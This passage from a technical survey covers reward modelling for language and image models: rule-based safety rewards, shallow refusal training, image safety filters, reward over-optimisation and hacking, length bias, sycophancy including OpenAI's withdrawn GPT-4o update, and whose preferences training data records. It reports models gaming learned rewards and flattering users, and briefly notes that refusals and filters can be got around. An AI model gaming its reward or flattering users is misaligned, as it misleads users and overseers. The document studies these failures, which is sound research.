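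One cause is vague labelling instructions. Labellers told only to prefer the safer response may choose a refusal when a careful answer would be better, or a refusal that lectures the user. Changing the policy later is also expensive, because comparisons made under the old policy may need relabelling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with judgements by an AI model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI went further in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* by breaking the policy into simple statements that a language model can check one at a time.

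Their policy first says what type of response each kind of request should get: a brief refusal, an empathetic refusal (for example, when a user mentions self-harm) or a full answer. Statements such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response is judgemental" then describe good and bad responses of each type. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates is added to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

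$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ on synthetic responses so that ideal responses scored above mediocre ones, and mediocre ones above unacceptable ones. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a preachy refusal at 1.0 and a polite one at 0.8. A weight of −0.5 for judgemental language lowers the preachy refusal to 0.5, below the polite one. If the developer decides that refusals should be shorter, it can change a rule and refit the weights instead of hiring people to relabel thousands of responses.

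The rule-based model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe content and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. The method works best when a policy can be split into statements that are easy to check, and it depends on how well the language model checks them.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) chooses safety rules based on the data used to train a reward model. PPO training with this reward on 12,000 prompts raised the SafetyBench scores of two small Llama 3.2 models that had already had safety training. The 1-billion-parameter model gained more than the 3-billion-parameter model. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions about topics such as privacy and illegal activity, so it measures knowledge of what is safe more than behaviour in conversation.

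OpenAI has since moved away from training models to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe content in the response according to its severity and otherwise increases with helpfulness. A model can then earn a good reward by giving general safety information about a chemical while leaving out dangerous details. This addresses the incentive that Bai and colleagues noticed, because a bare refusal no longer earns the highest reward if a more useful safe answer exists.

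### Does safety training change only the first few words?

Safety training may change a model less than its refusals suggest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. On harmful requests, the two differed most in the probabilities of the first few tokens of the response and much less afterwards. Even without safety training, a pretrained model usually went on to refuse when the researchers started its response with a few words of refusal.

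Training with a reward for the whole response could plausibly produce this pattern. Once a response begins with "I can't help with that", the rest of the refusal tends to follow, so changing the opening is enough to earn the reward. A KL penalty also discourages changes that do not increase the reward. But the experiments used fairly small open models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the pattern may be weaker in later models that reason at length before answering.

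Qi and colleagues proposed training on responses that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal, so that the model learns to recover even partway through a response. This made the models more robust to several attacks. They also proposed a loss for developers who fine-tune a safe model for a new purpose. It limits changes to the probabilities of the first tokens, where ordinary fine-tuning can easily undo the effects of safety training.

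People can still get around trained refusals, so developers also use separate filters. Bai and colleagues tested one that measured how far the model's internal activations for a request were from those for ordinary helpful requests. Without any harmful examples, it rated a red-teaming request as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. Training it on ten harmful examples raised this to 94%.

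### Image generators

The evidence that learned rewards improve safety is weaker for image generators than for language models. The best-known policy-gradient experiments trained models to produce attractive images or to match the prompt. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a balance of skin tones, which addressed bias rather than harmful content. ImageReward's annotators rated harmlessness, but the reward combines it with other qualities in a single score, so a beautiful but disturbing image may still score well.

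A developer could add safety to the reward directly. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* gives the example of a reward that is zero if an image is unsafe. The effect depends on the scale of the other scores. PickScore averages around 20, so a zero would be a heavy penalty. ImageReward averages close to zero for the early Stable Diffusion models, so an unsafe image with a score of zero would score higher than many safe ones.

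Multi-GRPO, described in the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, avoids this by normalising safety and the other rewards separately within each group, as DanceGRPO does, before taking a weighted sum. If one of 24 images is unsafe and gets a safety reward of 0 while the others get 1, its safety advantage is about −4.8 and that of each safe image is about +0.2. A rare failure therefore has a strong effect, but if all 24 images are unsafe, the safety reward has no effect.

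More of the published work on safety uses preference pairs. *SafetyDPO* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generated a harmful and a safe image for each of many risky prompts, and trained Stable Diffusion to prefer the safe one. The researchers trained a separate small adapter for each category of harm and merged the adapters. They report removing seven times as many harmful concepts as earlier methods. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park and colleagues, 2024) edited unsafe images to remove only the unsafe part, and paired each original with its edited version. The model learns what to change from the difference between the two images, and an extra term in the loss keeps its other outputs close to those of the original model. In both studies, the way the researchers made the pairs determined which image was labeled as preferred, so neither study tests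 whether ordinary human preferences make a generator safer.

Most such studies count unsafe images with automatic detectors for nudity or violence. They use different prompts, so their rates of unsafe images and their measures of lost image quality are hard to compare. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P, a commonly used set of about 4,700 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. It also introduced a method that steers the sampler away from unsafe concepts without retraining the model. On I2P, the method's strongest setting reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%, though stronger steering also changes more of the picture. Any safety reward should improve on this simpler method to justify the extra training.

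Data filtering removes unsafe images before pretraining. A model that has seen few such images is less able to produce them, but filters also remove harmless pictures. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its filters for DALL·E 2 had removed more images of women than of men, which made the model more likely to draw men. OpenAI had to reweight the data to correct this. Developers must also retrain the model whenever they change which images count as unsafe.

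An output classifier checks finished images and blocks the unsafe ones. Developers can update it without retraining the generator, and it doesn't affect the quality of the images it lets through. But it blocks only what it can detect. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) found that the classifier released with Stable Diffusion checked for sexual content but not violence. It also protects only users of services that run it, since anyone with a copy of an open model can leave the classifier out.

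Concept removal fine-tunes the generator to forget a particular subject. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues reversed the direction of classifier-free guidance and trained the network to output

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

whenever the prompt is the unwanted concept $c$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. A prompt for that concept then pushes the image away from it. For sexual content, this worked about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion and training on filtered data. It needs no reward model and no preference data, but developers have to name each concept in advance, and removing many of them can damage related images. As with trained refusals in text, later work has shown that users can sometimes recover what the training was meant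 to remove.

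## What goes wrong when the reward is optimised too far?

A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, most of which the generator produced before reinforcement learning. Its scores agree with people's judgements reasonably often on similar outputs, but the comparisons it learned from do not constrain its scores on very different ones, so those scores may be much too high or too low. A policy trained on the reward moves towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that score highly by mistake. In over-optimisation, or reward hacking, the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

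Choosing the highest score favours errors even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. The best-scoring of 100 responses then has an average score of 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8. A perfect reward model would have found a response with a quality of 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For normally distributed quality $X$ and error $Z$, both averaging zero,

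$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With this effect alone, quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. For quality to fall, the errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better in that data. The reward model then learns to reward length itself, and continues to do so for answers that are already too long.

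### Measuring the rise and fall

To trace this effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and checked the results with the gold model.

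The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how soon over-optimisation cancels it. Their values differ between methods. For example, if best-of-n has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, choosing the best of four responses gives a KL divergence of 0.64 and a gold score of 0.64. The score peaks at 1.0 with 147 responses, where the divergence is 4. With 60,000 responses it falls back to 0.66, barely higher than with four. If reinforcement learning has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 at a divergence of 20 and falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100.

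Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, so making the policy larger did not make over-optimisation start earlier.

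In one example from the experiment, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment does not measure how far its scores differ from people's judgements.

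Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence of over-optimisation in human judgements of summaries. They trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and people liked the summaries more at first and then much less. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

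### More comparisons and fresh ones

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit by treating responses as random draws from a normal distribution. The best of $n$ such draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so nobody can use it to find anything better than the best of those. The gain in true reward over the starting policy is therefore at most

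$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain. Returns clearly diminish under either form, and a straight line in $M$ reached only 0.571. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%. The experiments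 used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses instead of training a policy.

New comparisons may be more useful if they cover the outputs the policy has started to produce. Christiano and colleagues needed such comparisons to avoid their Pong failure, and Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week on fresh human data. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. In the example above, retraining once, halfway to the peak, would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 3.0. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage. Retraining also leaves the ordinary selection of random errors unchanged.

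### When does a KL penalty help?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping early. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, and at a given distance it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

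It did not hold for Flow-GRPO's training on object checks, where the penalty preserved image quality without lowering the final reward. This is probably because an image model can pass a check for four giraffes in many ways, some of which ruin the picture, and the penalty favours the ones closest to what the original model would have produced. There may be fewer ways to raise a single preference score for text.

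Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases a KL penalty gives no protection. They split the learned reward into true quality and error, and asked how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

Suppose the starting policy produces an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. Errors above 100 then occur once in 10,000 responses. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time raises expected reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of 0.036. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 needs to do so only 0.01% of the time for the same gain, and its KL divergence is 0.0008. By producing rarer and larger errors, a policy can raise expected reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence.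 Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so their true quality has not improved. If the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, which is light-tailed, the same two policies have KL divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so producing rarer errors does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty keeps improving true quality if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They accept that independence probably fails in practice, and the falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments also suggest that it does.

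The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, were close to a normal distribution. A targeted search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing worth exploiting, because producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by about 0.026. These reward models therefore showed no sign of the catastrophic failure, though a different reward could still have heavy tails. The proof shows only that such policies exist, not that PPO would find them.

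### Length

Length is the best-documented shortcut in text. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found a strong correlation between score and length. This correlation could be harmless if longer answers were better, as they partly were in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) tested this by training with a reward that depended only on length. In three settings, this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The main cause was the reward models, which easily learned a bias towards length from the preference data.

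The automatic judges that researchers use to measure the improvement often share this length bias. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports the effects of two corrections. AlpacaEval ranks chat models by GPT-4's preferences, and after its developers corrected for length, its correlation with a ranking based on users' votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The other correction, applied to the scores of 33 reward models, raised their average on the first RewardBench by 3.11 points.

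Overall accuracy hides length bias in a reward model because people often do prefer longer responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore splits test pairs into those where people preferred the longer response and those where they preferred the shorter one. Ranking by length alone would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. With a simple length penalty, one reward model still scored 79.8% on the first and 59.0% on the second. The paper's method, which learns how the reward varies with length and then corrects for it, lowered accuracy on the first group and raised it on the second. The corrected reward also tended to select shorter responses.

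Correcting for length removes only one of the shortcuts a model can use to increase its reward. In the experiments with DPO and related methods, a length correction did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, which suggests that a weak model uses the simplest feature that predicts people's choices.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied its causes in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports their finding that people comparing responses in Anthropic's dataset were more likely to choose one that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against reward models trained on such choices sometimes made responses less truthful.

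*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing responses are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring responses. Suppose a model accepts a user's false premise 30% of the time, and that doing so earns 0.5 more reward than correcting it. The best policy accepts the premise 54% of the time with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$, and 98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. If correcting the user earned 0.5 more instead, the same two penalties would give 14% and 0.3%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also notes that RLHF does not always make models more sycophantic, because the direction depends on the bias in the preference comparisons.

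*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a correction. It selects the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution from those that are no more sycophantic than the original model. To apply it, developers must recognise agreement with a false premise, which is easier for arithmetic than for a user's business plan.

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their ideas indiscriminately. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

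OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The account shows that measuring user approval more widely would not have caught the problem, because approval was part of it.

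### Images that satisfy only the reward

Black and colleagues found obvious over-optimisation in two of their DDPO experiments. When they rewarded images for being hard to compress, the model eventually produced only noise, which compresses badly. In the other experiment, they asked for a given number of animals and used the vision-language model LLaVA to check the result. The image model learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals, and LLaVA marked these images as correct. The researchers had no general remedy and chose a stopping point by looking at the images.

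Loss of diversity can be harder to notice, since each picture may look good on its own. A reward model that scores one image at a time doesn't reward variety. Suppose a generator draws two styles equally often before fine-tuning, and one scores 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the best policy draws the lower-scoring style in 27% of images. With $\beta=0.01$, it draws that style about once in 22,000 images. A perfectly accurate reward would have the same effect, so better reward models won't prevent it.

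Outputs became less diverse in Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, in long DRaFT runs, in AlignProp with full backpropagation, and in Kirk and colleagues' PPO experiments on summaries. The KL penalty prevented this in Flow-GRPO, but a strong penalty can also limit improvements that people would want.

*GARDO* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by applying the penalty only to images whose reward is uncertain. It also updates the reference model from time to time so that the penalty does not keep pulling an improved policy back to its starting point. To preserve variety, it gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The penalty would not apply to images that several reward models score wrongly in the same way, because those rewards would look certain.

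*DeRaDiff* (2026) allows developers to change the strength of the penalty after training. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for a penalty of $\beta$, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,(\pi^*)^{\lambda}\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta}$$

which is the best policy for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. For two denoising steps with the same variance, this mixture is another Gaussian whose mean lies between the original and fine-tuned means, so the sampler can compute it directly. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, setting $\lambda=0.5$ would reduce the share of the favoured style from 73% to 62%. Developers can then compare several settings without training a model for each. But mixing the individual steps only approximates mixing the distributions of finished images, and it requires running both networks. If the fine-tuned model has learned to add artefacts, a smaller $\lambda$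 weakens the artefacts and the improvements together.

### What happens with different rewards?

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator on several rewards and tracked which other scores rose or fell. They used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that generates images token by token, so their results may not apply exactly to diffusion models.

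The rewards were HPS, the human preference score; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. HPS and Grounding DINO were also used together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPS model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered both measures of prompt fidelity, Grounding DINO and ORM. The images became over-saturated, with vivid backgrounds. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved prompt fidelity, but the images became simpler and scored worse on aesthetics and preference. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, though the colours still looked unnatural.

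All four models drew structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards penalised such artefacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an artefact. The table shows how often each reward gave the clean image the higher score. Accuracy counts each tie as half correct.

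| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
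| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetics predictor and MANIQA did slightly worse than chance, so training on them could encourage artefacts. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, because they still count a distorted racket as a racket.

ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. The researchers did not retrain the model, but used a program that repeatedly rewrote the question based on the model's mistakes and kept the versions that best separated about 200 labelled images. The 80% may be an overestimate if those images came from the same collection as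 the test pairs.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made the images more realistic. The next table gives scores from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges images generated from prompts that require some knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes.

| Model | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
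| Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The larger model shows clear reward hacking. Training on HPS alone made its images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but did not restore faithfulness to the prompt. The smaller model improved on all three measures even with HPS alone, which does not fit the fall in prompt fidelity measured with Grounding DINO and ORM. The smaller model started out weak, so training may have helped it draw recognisable objects while making it worse at counting or placing them. People chose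 the labelled pairs, but automatic judges scored the trained models.

### Can several reward models correct each other?

Hong and colleagues combined rewards that measure different things. More often, a reward ensemble is several models trained for the same purpose, with a rule that lowers the score of outputs on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score one response 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and another 0.1, 1.5 and 2.0. The second response has the higher average, but ranking them by their lowest score, which is more cautious, puts the first ahead.

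In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested such rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. Cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n selection and reduced it in PPO. Combined with a small KL penalty, they prevented it in PPO without lowering performance. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles helped, especially if their members came from separate pretraining runs, but did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake.

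Hong and colleagues' table suggests why this matters for images. Neither an object detector nor a preference model caught a distorted racket, so the lower of their two scores would not reliably have revealed it. ArtifactReward helped because it measured something the others missed. But it is also a learned reward, and it wrongly favoured the flawed image in 39 of 202 pairs. A policy trained on it for long enough might learn to exploit such errors.

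### Over-optimisation in Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues, who built the latent reward model DiNa-LRM, found different problems when they used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. At first, both the DiNa-LRM reward and PickScore, which they did not train on, went up. In longer runs, PickScore levelled off or fell. By step 780 the generator was adding people the prompt had not mentioned and drifting towards an anime style, because the reward model tended to give such images higher scores. The reward model also tended to score attractive images above plainer ones that followed the prompt better. They report that KL penalties and adjusted clipping delayed these problems, but give no measurements of the delay.

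*GRPO-Guard* (2025) explains why ordinary clipping can fail in these models. Clipping should stop training from making a good denoising step much more likely in one update. For a Gaussian step whose mean moves by $\Delta\mu$, the log-ratio of the new probability to the old is

$$\log\rho = \frac{\Delta\mu}{\sigma}\,z-\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is the random noise in the sampled step. The first term averages zero, but the second is always negative. If the mean of every number in a 16,384-number latent moves by a fifth of a standard deviation, the average log-ratio is about −0.02, with random variation of only 0.0016. The ratio is then about 0.98 for nearly every sample and almost never reaches the upper limit, so clipping does not restrain updates that favour high-scoring images. GRPO-Guard shifts and rescales the ratios so that they centre on 1 and vary by a similar amount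 at every denoising step. It also balances the size of the updates across steps. The paper reports less over-optimisation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux. This corrects a fault in the algorithm, though a policy can still exploit an inaccurate reward through many small updates.

GRPO's normalisation enlarges tiny score differences between nearly equal images, even if they are only noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) addresses this by having a vision-language model judge every pair of images in the group and using each image's share of wins as its reward. In a group of four with a clear order, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The paper reports more stable training and less reward hacking than with pointwise scores. But a group of 24 images needs 276 comparisons, and if the judge's choices between similar images are close to random, normalising the win rates enlarges that noise too. If the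 judge consistently favoured saturated colours, the policy would also learn to produce them.

### Are reward gradients easier to exploit?

Zhang and colleagues suggested that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than policy gradients because they use the reward model's gradient directly. This is plausible, because an image classifier's gradient can be used to find changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but completely alter the output. A reward model's gradient could similarly push the generator towards patterns of noise that raise the score, whereas a policy gradient could reinforce those patterns only after the generator had produced them by chance.

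The evidence comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, in which human raters ranked ReFL below the policy gradient even though ReFL had the higher ImageReward score. This comparison is inconclusive because ReFL had also optimised the reward much further. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked very different at the same KL divergence but much more alike at the same proxy score. A fair test of reward gradients should likewise compare methods at the same score.

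DRaFT comes closer to such a test. Raters ranked it below the policy gradient even though the two reached nearly the same score, which modestly supports Zhang and colleagues' view. But part of the policy gradient's advantage may have come from the ordinary training on captioned images that they mixed into it. Hong and colleagues mention the claim only as a hypothesis, and their experiments show that reinforcement learning without reward gradients can also produce severe artefacts. DDPO's noise images are another example.

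Speed probably explains part of the difference. Reward gradients can reach a score in minutes that takes a policy gradient hours, so a developer who trains both for the same number of steps will see over-optimisation sooner with reward gradients. None of these studies asked people to compare images from the two methods at matched scores, so it is still unknown whether reward gradients also produce worse images at the same score.

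## Are human judgements a sound basis for alignment?

Research on over-optimisation treats human judgement as the standard that a reward model falls short of. But even a perfect reward model would reproduce any faults in that judgement. Critics argue that people disagree, that they misjudge work they cannot check, and that their preferences may be the wrong target even when measured well.

### Whose preferences does the training data record?

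Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT's behaviour reflects the preferences of several particular groups, and they do not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. Paid contractors chose between responses. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, settled difficult cases and hired them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the waiting list to become a customer had started with OpenAI employees. A customer's aims can also conflict with those of its product's users, for example if the customer wants them to spend as much time as possible on the product.

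The labellers often disagreed, but most comparisons had only one labeller each, to save money, so the data rarely showed which prompts they disagreed about. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that labellers from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text particularly affects that group.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes that roughly half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. It also cites studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though the cause is unclear.

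Image preference data has similar gaps, because much of it comes from small teams of contractors or from volunteers on the web. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) audited the LAION aesthetics predictor, which supplied one of DDPO's rewards. The predictor gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. This pattern could come from the raters, the images they rated or the underlying CLIP network. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people from many combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rated generated images, and these groups differed in what they considered harmful.

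### What does a single reward do with disagreement?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effect of hidden context, which is anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

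The reason is visible in the loss. At its minimum, the wins that the model predicts for each output $a$ must equal the wins in the data:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

An output with a higher average win rate must therefore get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

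Suppose 60% of people like a short answer best, then a medium one, then a long one. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. The table shows the results of fitting a reward to their comparisons, with the long answer's score set to zero.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against medium, 60% against long | 60% | 1.24 |
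| Medium | 40% against short, 100% against long | 70% | 1.55 |
| Long | 40% against short, 0% against medium | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks the majority's favourite second, predicting that 58% of people prefer the medium answer to the short one when in fact 60% prefer the short one. The medium answer may still be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the short answer would win if the long one were removed from the data, and that dependence is harder to defend.

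This also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's average win rate would fall to 40% and the short answer would win.

In other cases the majority wins when perhaps it should not. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If the information is worth 10 to the poorest fifth of users and $-1$ to everyone else, because it wastes their attention, the average benefit is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so training removes it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous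 if the people who hold them are extremists.

### Can a reward model represent disagreement?

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose addressing this by predicting a distribution of scores for each output, much as HPSv3 later did for images. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the output or that the labelling criteria conflict. Training can then use a score from the low end of the distribution as a cautious estimate.

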